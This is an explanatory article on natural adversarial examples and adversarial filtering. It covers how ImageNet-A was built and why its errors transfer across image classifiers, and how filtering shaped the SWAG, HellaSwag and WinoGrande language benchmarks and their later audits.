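# Natural adversarial examples found by filtering real data against a model

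## What a natural adversarial example is and how filtering finds one

A natural adversarial example is a real, unmodified input that a machine-learning model misjudges but a person does not. For example, ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, labels one photograph of a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the picture contains no pumpkin or carved face. The photograph belongs to ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 such pictures from *Natural Adversarial Examples* by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019). The set takes its name and categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that vision researchers have long used to train and compare models.

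Hendrycks and colleagues found the candle by downloading many labelled pictures, running ResNet-50 on them, deleting the ones it classified correctly and picking through the rest by hand. Variants of this procedure now exist for images and language, and the same few terms describe all of them. An *evaluator* is anything that assigns a label, score or verdict to an input. ResNet-50 is an evaluator, and so is a reward model (a network that scores a chatbot's answers during training), a grader that marks exam answers, or a test suite that passes or fails a program. The *candidate pool* is the collection of inputs before any filtering, and the *filter model* is the model whose errors determine which inputs stay. The *kept set* is what remains after the filter and any human check.

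*Yield* is the share of the pool, or of human attempts, that ends up in the kept set. For dragonflies it was about one in a thousand, with 80 photographs kept from a pool of 81,413, though the researchers say they could have kept hundreds more.

*Transfer* is the tendency of items that fool the filter model to fool other models too. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, gets only about 2% of ImageNet-A right. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of ImageNet-A's creators, uses the word more strictly: items transfer if an unseen model does not do significantly better on them than the filter model did. The looser sense allows for degrees, which matters because the filter model scores zero on a set made only of its own failures.

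### Searching near one image and searching a pool

The better-known kind of adversarial example is an altered image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use the term only for inputs made by adding a small, worst-case change to an example from a dataset. In their illustration, an attacker adds a calculated pattern to the pixels of a panda photograph, and the network labels the result a gibbon with high confidence.

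Basart gives the formal version. Take an image x and a classifier f that assigns a probability to every class. The attacker looks for a change ε such that

arg max f(x + ε) ≠ arg max f(x), with ‖ε‖ ≤ δ

where "arg max" picks out the class with the highest probability and δ caps the size of the change. A common cap is 8/255, which means that no pixel value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. With larger changes, an attacker could alter the picture so much that a human annotator would also give it a different label.

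The usual way to find such a change is to calculate which direction in pixel space raises the probability of a wrong class, then move the image slightly in that direction. According to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which first reported the phenomenon, the errors sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016) measures the success rate of a related kind of blind search. The experiment used small geometric distortions to generate a million new images of handwritten digits and tested them on three differently trained networks. About 2.2% of the images were adversarial.

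A filter changes nothing. It goes through a pool P of inputs x with labels y and keeps

K = { (x, y) in P : arg max f(x) ≠ y }

Filtering requires only the model's answers, not access to its internals. But the filtering formula includes the label y, which the attack formula lacks. A perturbed panda keeps the original photograph's label because the change is too small to turn it into anything else, so checking that the model's answer changed is enough. A photograph from the web has no original, so someone must label it, and the filter's accuracy depends on that label being correct.

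Filtering resembles a perturbation attack. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that such an attack is also a kind of selection, since it picks a hard case out of all the permitted changes to one image. But an attack searches slightly altered versions of a single picture, most of which no camera would produce, while a filter searches pictures that already exist.

### Why an untouched photograph can count as adversarial

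The candle would not qualify under the 2014 definition, since nobody perturbed it. Ian Goodfellow was the first author of both the 2014 paper and a 2017 OpenAI post, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, which uses a broader definition. It defines an adversarial example as any input "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Small changes to pixels are only one way to do that.

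Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopted the broad definition. Under it, the important thing is that an adversary supplied the input, which need not be special in any way. They then considered what real attackers are free to do. The most constrained attacker receives an image and may make only changes that nobody could detect. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has more freedom and can crop the video or re-film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate this as long as they can follow the fight. Other attackers do not start from a given input. They may submit anything that looks real, anything with the required content (such as any picture of a cat), or anything at all.

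An attacker with that much freedom can look for real photographs that models get wrong and submit those, so he doesn't need to calculate pixel patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues use this argument to bring their photographs under the broad definition, writing that real images may be "constructed or chosen adversarially".

Treating "chosen" as "designed" stretches the word somewhat. Whoever photographed the candle was presumably not trying to fool a neural network; only the person who later selected the picture had that intention. Basart mentions a better fit for the definition from earlier work, a hypothetical "adversarial photographer" who picks the camera viewpoint to cause an error. Taken strictly, the broad definition also has the odd result that the same photograph is adversarial if someone selects it for its effect on a model, but an ordinary test error if it turns up in a random sample.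 A simpler definition leaves out the attacker and counts any real input that a model gets wrong and people get right, however it was found. Filtering is then one way to find such inputs in bulk.

### Three procedures

Researchers collect these inputs in three main ways.

1. **Keep only the failures.** Run a large labelled pool past the filter model, delete everything it gets right, and have people check what remains. ImageNet-A is the standard case.
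2. **Remove only the easy items.** Run the pool past a filter model and delete the items it finds easiest. The rest stays, including items the model may well get right. Basart describes this as the usual practice in language tests, where the aim is to get rid of questions that a model can answer from a spurious cue, some incidental feature that happens to go with the right answer.
3. **Let people write until the model errs.** Here there is no pool to begin with. A writer composes an input, sees the model's answer, and earns a reward if the answer is wrong. This is *model-in-the-loop collection*.

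The first two are forms of *adversarial filtering*, which means removing from a pool the items that a filter model gets right or finds easy. They produce rather different tests, because keeping only the failures gives a collection of the hardest cases someone could find, while removing only the easiest items may leave a pool much like the original.

All three depend on a trusted label. For ImageNet-A, the labels came from members of the public who had tagged their own pictures on the nature site iNaturalist and the photo site Flickr. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred such sites to search engines, which rank images with convolutional networks, the same family of models as ResNet-50. Search results might therefore already lack the pictures that such networks get wrong. The later account in Basart's thesis, though, also lists the search engine DuckDuckGo as a source. In model-in-the-loop collection,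 the writer supplies both the input and the correct answer. The writer also gains when the model's answer differs from theirs, which is a good reason to have somebody else confirm the writer's answer.

Keeping only failures also requires a very large pool, because a good model is usually right. Basart notes that if the team had used only the original ImageNet test images, some categories would have had no pictures left after the first round of filtering. Human writers avoid the need for a large pool by targeting the model's weak points, but this takes more time.

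People then review the photographs that pass the filter. Some have the wrong tag, some show two objects that could each be the answer, and some are too unclear for anyone to identify the object. The filter lets these through because a model is likely to "fail" on them. The ImageNet-A team had graduate students memorise the list of categories and label the pictures by hand over several months.

### The origin in hard-example mining

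Collecting a model's mistakes is a much older practice than ImageNet-A. Sung (1996), in the MIT thesis *Learning and Example Selection for Object and Pattern Detection*, used it to train a face detector. Such a detector needs examples of faces and of everything else, and the second category is difficult because any image patch without a face qualifies. For later detectors of this type, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, put the imbalance as high as 100,000 background patches for every object.

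Sung's answer was a loop he called "boot-strap". The loop starts with a small set of non-faces, trains the detector, and runs it over pictures that contain no faces. Every patch the detector marks as a face must be a mistake, so the loop adds all of those patches, or a random part of them, to the training set as non-faces and trains the detector again.

Sung compared the loop with random selection by training two detectors on the same 4,150 faces and roughly 40,000 non-faces each. One detector's non-faces included about 6,000 from the second round of the loop, while the other's were all chosen at random. On 23 cluttered images containing 147 faces, the detector trained on its own mistakes raised 13 false alarms and missed 23 faces, while the other raised 44 and missed 15. That is 36 errors against 59, on a small test. The examples from the loop taught the detector to reject things that nearly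 look like faces, but it also rejected more real faces. If anything, the comparison understates the loop's benefit, because Sung built part of the second detector from near-misses that the loop had found for the first.

The loop became a standard tool called hard negative mining. Shrivastava and colleagues trace it back to Sung and his supervisor Tomaso Poggio, "if not earlier", and follow its use through two decades of detectors for pedestrians and other objects. Their own version works at every training step instead of in separate rounds, ranking the candidate patches by how badly the network currently does on them and training on the worst. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* explicitly connects adversarial perturbations to hard negative mining, and Hendrycks and colleagues do the same for selected photographs. Basart cites Sung for the technique of adversarial filtration itself.

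ImageNet-A differs from Sung's loop in two ways. Sung fed the mistakes back into training so that the detector would stop making them, while ImageNet-A uses them as a fixed test for other people's models. Sung's labels were also certain, because any face detected in a picture without faces is a mistake, whereas a photograph that a stranger has tagged "dragonfly" may not show one. The filter keeps every image on which the model and the label disagree, whichever is wrong, and discards the rest, which is usually most of the pool. Wrong labels therefore tend to be more common among the images it keeps than in the original pool, until people remove them.

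So people can dispute whether the items in any kept set are errors by the model or by whoever supplied the labels, and how well human review tells the two apart. Where the labels are sound, people can still disagree about why the model fails. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute many of the errors in ImageNet-A to a reliance on colour, texture and background, but they also mention fog, defocus and objects that block the view, which would make a picture harder for any viewer. There is also a dispute about how often models fail in this way. A set of 7,500 photographs shows that such failures exist and that people who search hard enough can find thousands of them. But the size of the set depends on how many pictures the team downloaded and chose to keep, so it doesn't indicate how often a model would fail on unselected pictures.

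## The view that filtering exposes weaknesses that models share

ResNet-50 was the only model used to filter the photographs in ImageNet-A, but the other classifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on them also did badly. They concluded that models "have similar blindspots and make correlated errors", and that the standard ImageNet test is too easy to reveal this. If they are right, an attacker can fool an unseen classifier by testing photographs on a public model and submitting the ones that model misclassifies.

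How well the result supports the conclusion depends on how the team chose the photographs, because a strict enough filter makes other models more likely to fail too.

### How the team built ImageNet-A

The standard ImageNet task has 1,000 categories, and some are so similar that confusing them means little, such as Norwich terrier and Norfolk terrier. The team kept 200 categories for which they thought a mix-up would be egregious, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They avoided rare categories (snow leopard), things that have changed a lot since 2012 (iPod), vague categories (spiral), common backdrops (valley) and categories that often overlap with others, such as "honeycomb" and "bee house". Some overlap remains, because the list includes both "candle" and "jack-o'-lantern", and jack-o'-lanterns often contain candles.

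The team ran two versions of ResNet-50 on the images it downloaded from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. Both versions had been trained on all 1,000 categories. One was then trained further on the chosen 200, and for the other, the team ignored the outputs for the remaining 800.

Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. If either network got any of its crops right, the team deleted the photograph. They also deleted it if either network gave the correct category a probability above 15%. So a photograph x with label y survived only if, for both networks m and all ten crops c,

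arg max f_m(x_c) ≠ y and p_m(y | x) ≤ 0.15

where x_c is one crop and p_m(y | x) is the probability that network m gives to the correct category.

This is much stricter than keeping every photograph that a model misclassifies. Suppose a network gives a picture of a dragonfly 45% for "banana" and 40% for "dragonfly". The network is wrong, but only narrowly, and a slightly different network might well get it right. The ImageNet-A filter removes such pictures because the team wanted errors in which the correct answer was far from being the top prediction, as in a typical perturbation attack.

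The researchers also wanted many kinds of error, but some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were far more common than others. They therefore made a shortlist in which each confusion of one category with another appeared at most 15 times. With that cap, 7,500 photographs must include at least 500 different confusions.

The graduate students chose pictures from this shortlist that each showed a single, recognisable object of the right kind. The shortlist had more than 1,000 photographs for some categories, and the finished set has about 38 per category. The team estimates that human accuracy on the finished set is about 90%. People's answers differ from the label on the remaining tenth, so those photographs don't meet the definition of a natural adversarial example.

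### How other models scored

The interesting scores are those of models that were not used for the filtering. The table gives some of the results that Hendrycks and colleagues published. They cover models available up to early 2021, and later models do much better.

| Model | Description | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | very small convolutional network | 1.12% |
| AlexNet | convolutional network from 2012 | 1.77% |
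| DenseNet-121 | convolutional network with a different wiring from ResNet | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50 | same design as the filter models, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | deeper version of ResNet-50 | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | wider relative of ResNet | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-50 | ResNet-50 with redesigned building blocks | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152 | deeper version of Res2Net-50 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | transformer, not a convolutional network | 28.2% |

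On ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 categories, Basart puts the usual score at 90% or more. Guessing at random would give 0.5%.

The newly trained ResNet-50 has the same design as the filter models but started from different random values. It gets only 2.17% right, so the failures are not accidents of one particular training run. DenseNet-121 has a different design and scores almost exactly the same, so for these two networks at least, changing the design helped no more than retraining the same one.

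The case is weaker for models further down the table. DeiT-base gets about 13 times as many photographs right as the new ResNet-50, so it's hard to say that the set transfers to it in Basart's strict sense. The set does transfer in the looser sense, because DeiT-base still gets more than 70% of the photographs wrong.

Some of the drop from 90% to 2% could also come from the change in the source of the pictures rather than from the filter. The 90% was measured on ImageNet's own test pictures, which other people collected in a different way, while ImageNet-A comes from new downloads. A cleaner comparison would use a random, human-checked sample of the same downloads. For dragonflies the change of source probably matters little, since the first filter removed about nine in ten of the downloaded pictures, though it allowed the networks up to twenty attempts at each one.

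### What independent errors would look like

Suppose that two models each get 10% of photographs wrong, and that their errors have nothing to do with each other. Now collect the first model's failures and show them to the second. Knowing that the first model failed tells you nothing about the second, so

P(second wrong | first wrong) = P(second wrong) = 10%

and the second model would get 90% of the collection right. DenseNet-121 got about 2% of ImageNet-A right.

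The models' errors must overlap, because no filter, however strict, could produce that result from independent errors. If each model independently had a 10% chance of misclassifying any photograph, then even after twenty models had misclassified a photograph, the next would have only a 10% chance of doing so. But the strictness of the filter does affect how large the overlap looks.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,600 photographs, every model fails on 80, has an even chance of getting another 160 right, and gets the other 1,360 right. One model will make about 160 errors, or 10%. A second model will repeat about 120 of those errors, or 75%. Keeping only the photographs that four models all get wrong leaves about 90, made up of the 80 that every model fails on and 10 of the uncertain ones. A fifth model will fail on about 85 of those 90, or 94%.

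Only the filter differs between the two cases; the models and photographs are the same. A strict filter can remove most photographs other than the 80 hopeless ones, but it can't create those 80. The ImageNet-A filter, with its two networks, ten crops and 15% rule, is strict in this way. Twenty predictions from two closely related networks provide much less information than predictions from twenty independent models, though. DenseNet-121's 98% failure rate therefore overstates how often the two kinds of network fail together on ordinary pictures.

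Comparing models on unfiltered images is a better guide to how much their weaknesses overlap. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied why researchers could reuse the ImageNet test for years without their models overfitting to it. They compared all 2,145 possible pairs of 66 image classifiers and found that, on average, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of the pictures. If the models had made their errors independently, the figure would have been 62%.

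These figures give a rough estimate of how many errors two models share. The average accuracy of the 66 models was 75.6%, so two average models are each wrong on 24.4% of pictures. They disagree on about 15% of pictures, so the first is wrong and the second is right on about 7.5%. Both are therefore wrong on about 16.9% of pictures (24.4 minus 7.5), which means that the second model repeats about 69% of the first model's errors. If the errors were independent, it would repeat about 24%.

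So the overlap that Hendrycks and colleagues describe also exists on ordinary pictures, though at a lower level than their scores suggest. The difference between 98% and 69% doesn't measure the filter's effect alone, because the 69% comes from the full 1,000 categories, which include terrier breeds that look nearly identical. Some of the shared errors may also come from wrong labels, since a model that gives the true answer is then marked wrong.

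### Weaker and stronger models

Given this overlap, AlexNet's failure on ImageNet-A is not surprising. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) compared pairs of the same 66 models and measured how often the weaker model was right on a picture that the stronger one got wrong. This happened on fewer than 9% of pictures for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for 76% of the pairs. It was rarer for pairs with a larger gap in accuracy.

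If a filter model is wrong on 24% of pictures and a weaker model is right on 5 of those 24 percentage points, the weaker model fails on the other 19. That is about four-fifths of the filter model's errors, even before the filter is made stricter. Failures collected with ResNet-50 should therefore carry over to most weaker networks.

Stronger models are a more demanding test of this view, because a model that makes fewer errors overall must correctly classify some of the pictures the weaker model gets wrong. If the filter model is wrong on 24% of pictures and a newer one on 12%, the newer one can repeat at most half of the filter model's errors. A strict filter can still select the pictures in that half. Even so, ResNet-152's score of 6.05% is better evidence for a shared weakness than AlexNet's 1.77%, because a stronger network was more likely to classify the filtered pictures correctly.

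Basart regards transfer in both directions as a special feature of ImageNet-A. He contrasts it with the most common filtering method for language tests, whose examples do not transfer to weaker models. Mania and Sra's work suggests that we should expect transfer to weaker models from image classifiers anyway.

### What the human selection adds

The students who picked the final photographs could have raised or lowered the measured transfer. A mislabelled photograph "fools" every accurate model, so removing such photographs lowered the measured transfer. But the students also kept only some of the valid photographs on the shortlist. If they preferred the most striking failures, and if those also tend to fool other networks, their choices raised it. The published scores don't show which effect was larger.

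The selection has a clearer effect on the gap between people and models. The filter kept photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, and from those the students chose ones that a person can recognise. The models' low score and people's 90% therefore both result partly from selection. The gap shows that such photographs exist, but it is weak evidence of how much better people are at recognising pictures in general.

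Whether models and people err on the same pictures is a question for an experiment that selects neither for model failure nor for human success. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, made such a comparison, using a measure they call error consistency. It starts from how often two observers are both right or both wrong, c_obs, and subtracts the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance, c_exp:

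κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. The averages from Mania and colleagues, 0.85 and 0.62, give a κ of about 0.6.

Geirhos and his co-authors compared the answers of ten people with those of sixteen standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The test pictures were line drawings, black silhouettes and photographs with the texture of a different object. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. In all three experiments, the networks agreed with one another about which pictures were hard more than people did. The consistency between networks and people was close to zero for the line drawings and the swapped textures.

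This supports the idea that convolutional networks share weaknesses that people don't have, but only indirectly, because all three kinds of picture were artificial. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people and networks both scored about 96% on this simpler 16-category task, which leaves few errors to compare.

Geirhos and colleagues also note that a high κ doesn't prove that two systems use the same strategy. Systems that share a strategy should make errors on the same inputs, but systems with different strategies can do so too. The same caution applies to ImageNet-A, where the accuracy scores don't even record which wrong answer a model gave. If one network labels a dragonfly a banana and another labels it a shovel, both answers are marked wrong. Transfer therefore shows that the same photographs are hard for different networks, but not whether the networks fail for the same reason.

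### What the team tried as a remedy

If a known flaw in training caused the failures, an existing fix might remove them. The team tried several fixes, mostly on ResNet-50, using the newly trained network's 2.17% as the baseline.

The obvious candidate was adversarial training, the standard defence against perturbation attacks. At each step, an attack looks for the small change to a training picture that raises the network's error most, and the network then learns from the altered picture:

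min over θ of E[ max over x′ of L(x′, y; θ) ], with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L for its error, and ε for the largest permitted change to any pixel. A ResNet-50 trained in this way scored 1.68% on ImageNet-A, slightly below the baseline. In the first version of their study, Hendrycks and colleagues had found a slight gain with a related network, ResNeXt-50, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 89.22% to 81.88% when it was trained against the strongest attack. In both cases, training a network to resist tiny changes to a picture did almost nothing to improve its accuracy on the unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A.

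Another method repaints the training pictures in the style of artworks, so that an object's texture no longer reveals its category and the network has to rely more on shape. This added only 0.13 percentage points, which fits poorly with the team's suspicion that networks rely too much on texture. If texture were the main cause of the failures, one would expect a larger gain, unless the repainting failed to change how the network treats ordinary photographs.

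Basart reports that other ways of altering the training pictures did somewhat better. Cutout, which hides random regions of each picture, reached 4.4%. Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, reached 6.6%. CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, did best at 7.3%.

The next step was to try more data. The standard networks had all learned from the same ImageNet pictures, so their shared weakness might come from those pictures rather than from the networks. Basart describes three tests of this idea.

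The team first trained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of scenes, and then on ImageNet. Other researchers had suggested that networks trained on scenes learn different features, but this network's accuracy was only 1.56%. Replacing Places365 with ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million pictures in about 21,000 categories, raised the accuracy to 11.41%. The training data therefore matters, but the network still misclassified almost nine in ten photographs after training on roughly ten times the usual amount of data.

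In the third test, the team trained the baseline ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 photographs, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy stayed below 2%. The correct category was among the network's five best guesses for fewer than 5% of the photographs, compared with 2.5% for five random guesses.

Sung's face detector learned from its own mistakes, but ResNet-50 did not. ResNet-50 may fail on the photographs in so many different ways that training on examples of some failures doesn't help with others. The team's cap on repeated confusions would have increased this variety. Another possibility is that there were too few examples. Sung had about 6,000 second-round mistakes to teach a single distinction between faces and everything else, while the 6,000 photographs from ImageNet-A provided only about 30 for each of 200 categories. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is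 right, but it makes it unlikely that the whole set depends on one simple trick that a network could quickly unlearn.

### Why the team turned to architecture

Changing the network's design helped most. Replacing the building blocks of ResNet-50 with those of Res2Net raised the score from 2.17% to 14.59%, a larger gain than training on the extra images in ImageNet-21K produced. Larger networks also scored higher within each family. DeiT-tiny, the smallest of the transformers, scored 7.25%, about a quarter of DeiT-base's score.

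In an early experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues added Squeeze-and-Excitation, which they describe as a form of self-attention, to a large ResNeXt. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on ordinary pictures of the 200 categories, but by about ten points on ImageNet-A. They concluded that the standard test can hide a real improvement, and that better architectures are a promising way to make networks more robust.

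These gains also limit the claim about shared weaknesses. If new building blocks can fix an eighth of the failures without any new data, at least those failures are specific to certain designs and not common to image classifiers in general. The team mostly words its claim as one about "current" convolutional networks.

Another possible explanation for the gains is that, because the photographs were selected using ResNet-50, a network could score higher just by making different errors from ResNet-50, without making fewer errors overall. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that some of the photographs are blurred, foggy or partly blocked, and that networks in general are known to have trouble with such pictures, so differing from ResNet-50 would not be enough to solve the whole set. But they say these pictures are only "a small but sizeable share" of ImageNet-A,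 so their reply does not answer the objection for most of the photographs.

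## The view that filtering removes shortcuts from language tests

Language researchers began filtering their tests because models were scoring suspiciously well. One such test, Stanford's SNLI, has about 550,000 training items. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In one item, the premise describes a woman in a green shirt who is about to run on a treadmill, and the hypothesis is "A woman is preparing to sleep on a treadmill." You can guess that this is a contradiction without reading the premise, because people rarely sleep on treadmills and the writer was probably trying to contradict something.

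Models can learn to make such guesses. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the hypotheses alone. It got 72% of the answers right, compared with about a third for random guessing. People who write thousands of test items fall into habits, and a model trained on some of the items can use those habits to answer the rest.

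Yejin Choi and her colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI proposed filtering as the remedy. They start with a weak learner, which is too simple to have the skill being tested. If it can predict an item's answer, the item probably contains a spurious cue and should be removed. The remaining items should then require the skill. This last step is doubtful because those items may contain cues that the weak learner missed. The group's first filtered test proved to have this problem within about two months.

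### SWAG

In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built 113,000 multiple-choice questions from video and film captions. Each question describes a scene and offers four endings. In one scene, a woman on a stage sits down at a piano. In the right ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and in one of the wrong ones she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

The right ending to a SWAG question is normally the real next caption, but a language model wrote the wrong endings. Because only part of each question is real data, SWAG questions at best partly fit the definition of a natural adversarial example. In about 26,000 questions, the right ending is also machine-written, because a human checker preferred it to the real caption. The team kept those questions out of the test set.

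The filtering worked as follows.

1. The language model wrote 1,023 endings for each scene, and nine of them became the provisional wrong endings.
2. The team trained a discriminator, a model that tells real endings from machine-written ones, on a random 80% of the scenes.
3. In the other 20%, they looked for wrong endings that the discriminator easily recognised as fake. They replaced up to two per scene with endings from the 1,023 that it found more convincing.
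4. They split the scenes again at random, retrained the discriminator and repeated the replacement until its accuracy stopped falling.

The discriminator combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, its word choice and how predictable the text was. Style shouldn't reveal what happens next in a video, so any success had to come from a stylistic shortcut. The discriminator's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

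Human checkers then removed gibberish and wrong endings that were too plausible. The best available model scored 59.2% on the finished test, while a majority vote of five people scored 88%. The team warned that "subtle artifacts still likely remain", because the filter had relied only on style.

SWAG came out in August 2018. In October, Google researchers released BERT, a much stronger language model, which scored over 86%.

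To investigate how BERT had done it, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested the model on versions of SWAG with parts removed or scrambled. Without the scene, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 74.8%, so it could answer most questions from the endings alone. With the scene but with the words of each ending in random order, its accuracy fell by less than ten points. With no scene and scrambled endings, it still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored on complete questions. They attributed this to BERT having mostly learned to distinguish human writing from machine writing.

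A stronger discriminator would not have fixed SWAG. When the team repeated the filtering with BERT as the discriminator, BERT's accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model never fell below about 75%. On endings from GPT, a better language model, it fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This kind of filter can only choose among the endings it has, so if all 1,023 share a flaw, replacing one with another doesn't remove it.

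### HellaSwag and its later audits

For HellaSwag, GPT wrote the wrong endings and BERT filtered them. The team also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, with two-sentence endings. They call this length a "Goldilocks" zone, in which GPT writes enough nonsense for people to notice but BERT often fails to detect it.

Video captions needed more human work. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on them, but people scored only 60%, because many surviving wrong endings were sensible. Human checkers replaced these endings over several rounds until people reached 94%. On the finished set of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. The best model on SWAG before BERT scored only 33.3%, although it was not used in the filtering.

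Zellers and his co-authors also estimated that matching people by training larger models in the same way would take more than 100,000 years on a single graphics card, unless the algorithms improved.

Models reached that point much sooner. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) tested several models on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag's public validation set. Their figures imply that Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model of moderate size, scored about 92%, which leaves little room to tell better models apart.

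The audit also repeated the test that had exposed SWAG, removing the scene from each question, and Qwen still got about 70% right. For example, nobody needs the scene to answer one question about shaving. In the right ending, the man holds up a razor and begins shaving his face. In the wrong endings, he eats food on a ladder while talking, rolls a towel down by way of a washer and dryer, or wipes someone's face and leads into a man playing another person's flute. Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to annotate the questions, and it labeled 85% of them as having wrong endings with utterly implausible wording, such as a recommendation of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

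Across all the models tested, about 68% of answers stayed the same when the scene was removed. Chizhov and his co-authors conclude that the scene plays no decisive role in those cases. This goes too far, because a model can use the scene properly and still choose the ending it would have chosen without it. The scene also raised Qwen's score by 22 points, so it matters for at least a fifth of the questions. But a score of 70% without the scene is far above the 25% expected from guessing, because HellaSwag's team deliberately looked for nonsense that people could detect and BERT could not, and later models can detect it too.

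Models may also have seen the answers in training, since WikiHow is on the open web. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, found that models with high HellaSwag scores tend to score very differently on the test's WikiHow questions than on its caption questions. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that leaked answers are the main cause of the high scores models get without seeing the scene, because models often repeat their wrong answers too. They can't rule this out for models whose training data is secret.

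### How AFLite works

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", in *WinoGrande*. It removes predictable items from an existing pool, so it doesn't need a machine to write any.

AFLite was built for questions about whom or what a word in a sentence refers to. In one, William could only climb beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak. The answer is William, and a model can find it without knowing anything about climbing, by matching the negative tone of "weak" to that of "could only climb beginner walls". AFLite removed this question. It kept one in which Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school.

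The algorithm has five steps.

1. Train a language model on a small part of the pool, then discard that part. Use the model to turn every other item into a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding.
2. Split the items at random and train a linear classifier on one part. Such a classifier only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Use it to predict the answers in the other part, and repeat with many new splits (64 for WinoGrande).
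3. Give each item i a predictability score, counting only classifiers that did not train on it:

   p(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i

4. Remove the k items with the highest scores, provided that each score is at least τ. For WinoGrande, k was 500 and τ was 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining items until fewer than k of them reach the threshold.

The average of the scores estimates how accurate a linear classifier will be on items it hasn't seen. Le Bras and colleagues define the ideal filter as one that finds the subset, above some minimum size, where this accuracy is lowest. There are too many subsets to check, so AFLite approximates the ideal by removing one slice at a time.

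A toy version with six items is small enough to work through by hand. Each embedding is a single number, positive if the tone of the sentence points to the first person named and negative if it points to the second. The classifier averages the numbers for each answer and puts its boundary halfway between the two averages. Holding out every possible pair of items gives 15 splits and five predictions per item.

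| Item | Tone | Right answer | Correct predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | first | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| B | +4 | first | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| C | +1 | first | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| D | +2 | second | 0 of 5 | 0.0 |
| E | −1 | second | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| F | −6 | second | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |

When the split holds out A and F, the classifier trains on B and C, which average 2.5, and on D and E, which average 0.5, so the boundary is at 1.5. A lies above it and F below it, and the classifier predicts both correctly.

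With k = 3 and τ = 0.75, the first round removes A, B and F. E also passes the threshold but falls outside the slice, so it stays for now. In the second round, the classifier predicts each of the remaining items, C, D and E, after training on the other two, and gets all three wrong. E was predictable only because the classifier had learned from the other items that tone gives away the answer. No item reaches the threshold any more, so the filter stops and keeps all three.

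### WinoGrande

The real filter started with about 47,000 questions written by paid workers and kept 12,282. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the resulting test, compared with 94% for people.

But RoBERTa reached 79.1% only by training on the removed questions as well. When Sakaguchi and his co-authors trained it on only the 9,248 training questions that AFLite kept, it did no better than chance. It scored 74.7% when they trained it on 10,234 questions chosen at random from the full training set, most of which AFLite had removed.

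The shortcut argument does not easily explain why training on the removed questions helped. If those questions taught only shortcuts and the kept questions contained none, training on them should not have helped. Either the removed questions also teach some of the intended skill, or the kept questions still contain cues that a model can learn from the removed ones. AFLite also selects questions whose answers are hard to predict from one another, so a model trained only on the kept set is bound to do poorly.

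The filter also weakened a safeguard against shortcuts. Workers had written the questions in pairs that differ by a word or so and have opposite answers, so anything the two versions share can't give the answer away. In the pair about climbing, replacing "weak" with "strong" makes Jason the answer. AFLite often removed one question of a pair and kept the other. By the WinoGrande team's count, about a third of the kept questions have lost their partner. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the figure at slightly more than half, and objects that many kept questions don't meet the original rules for this kind of test.

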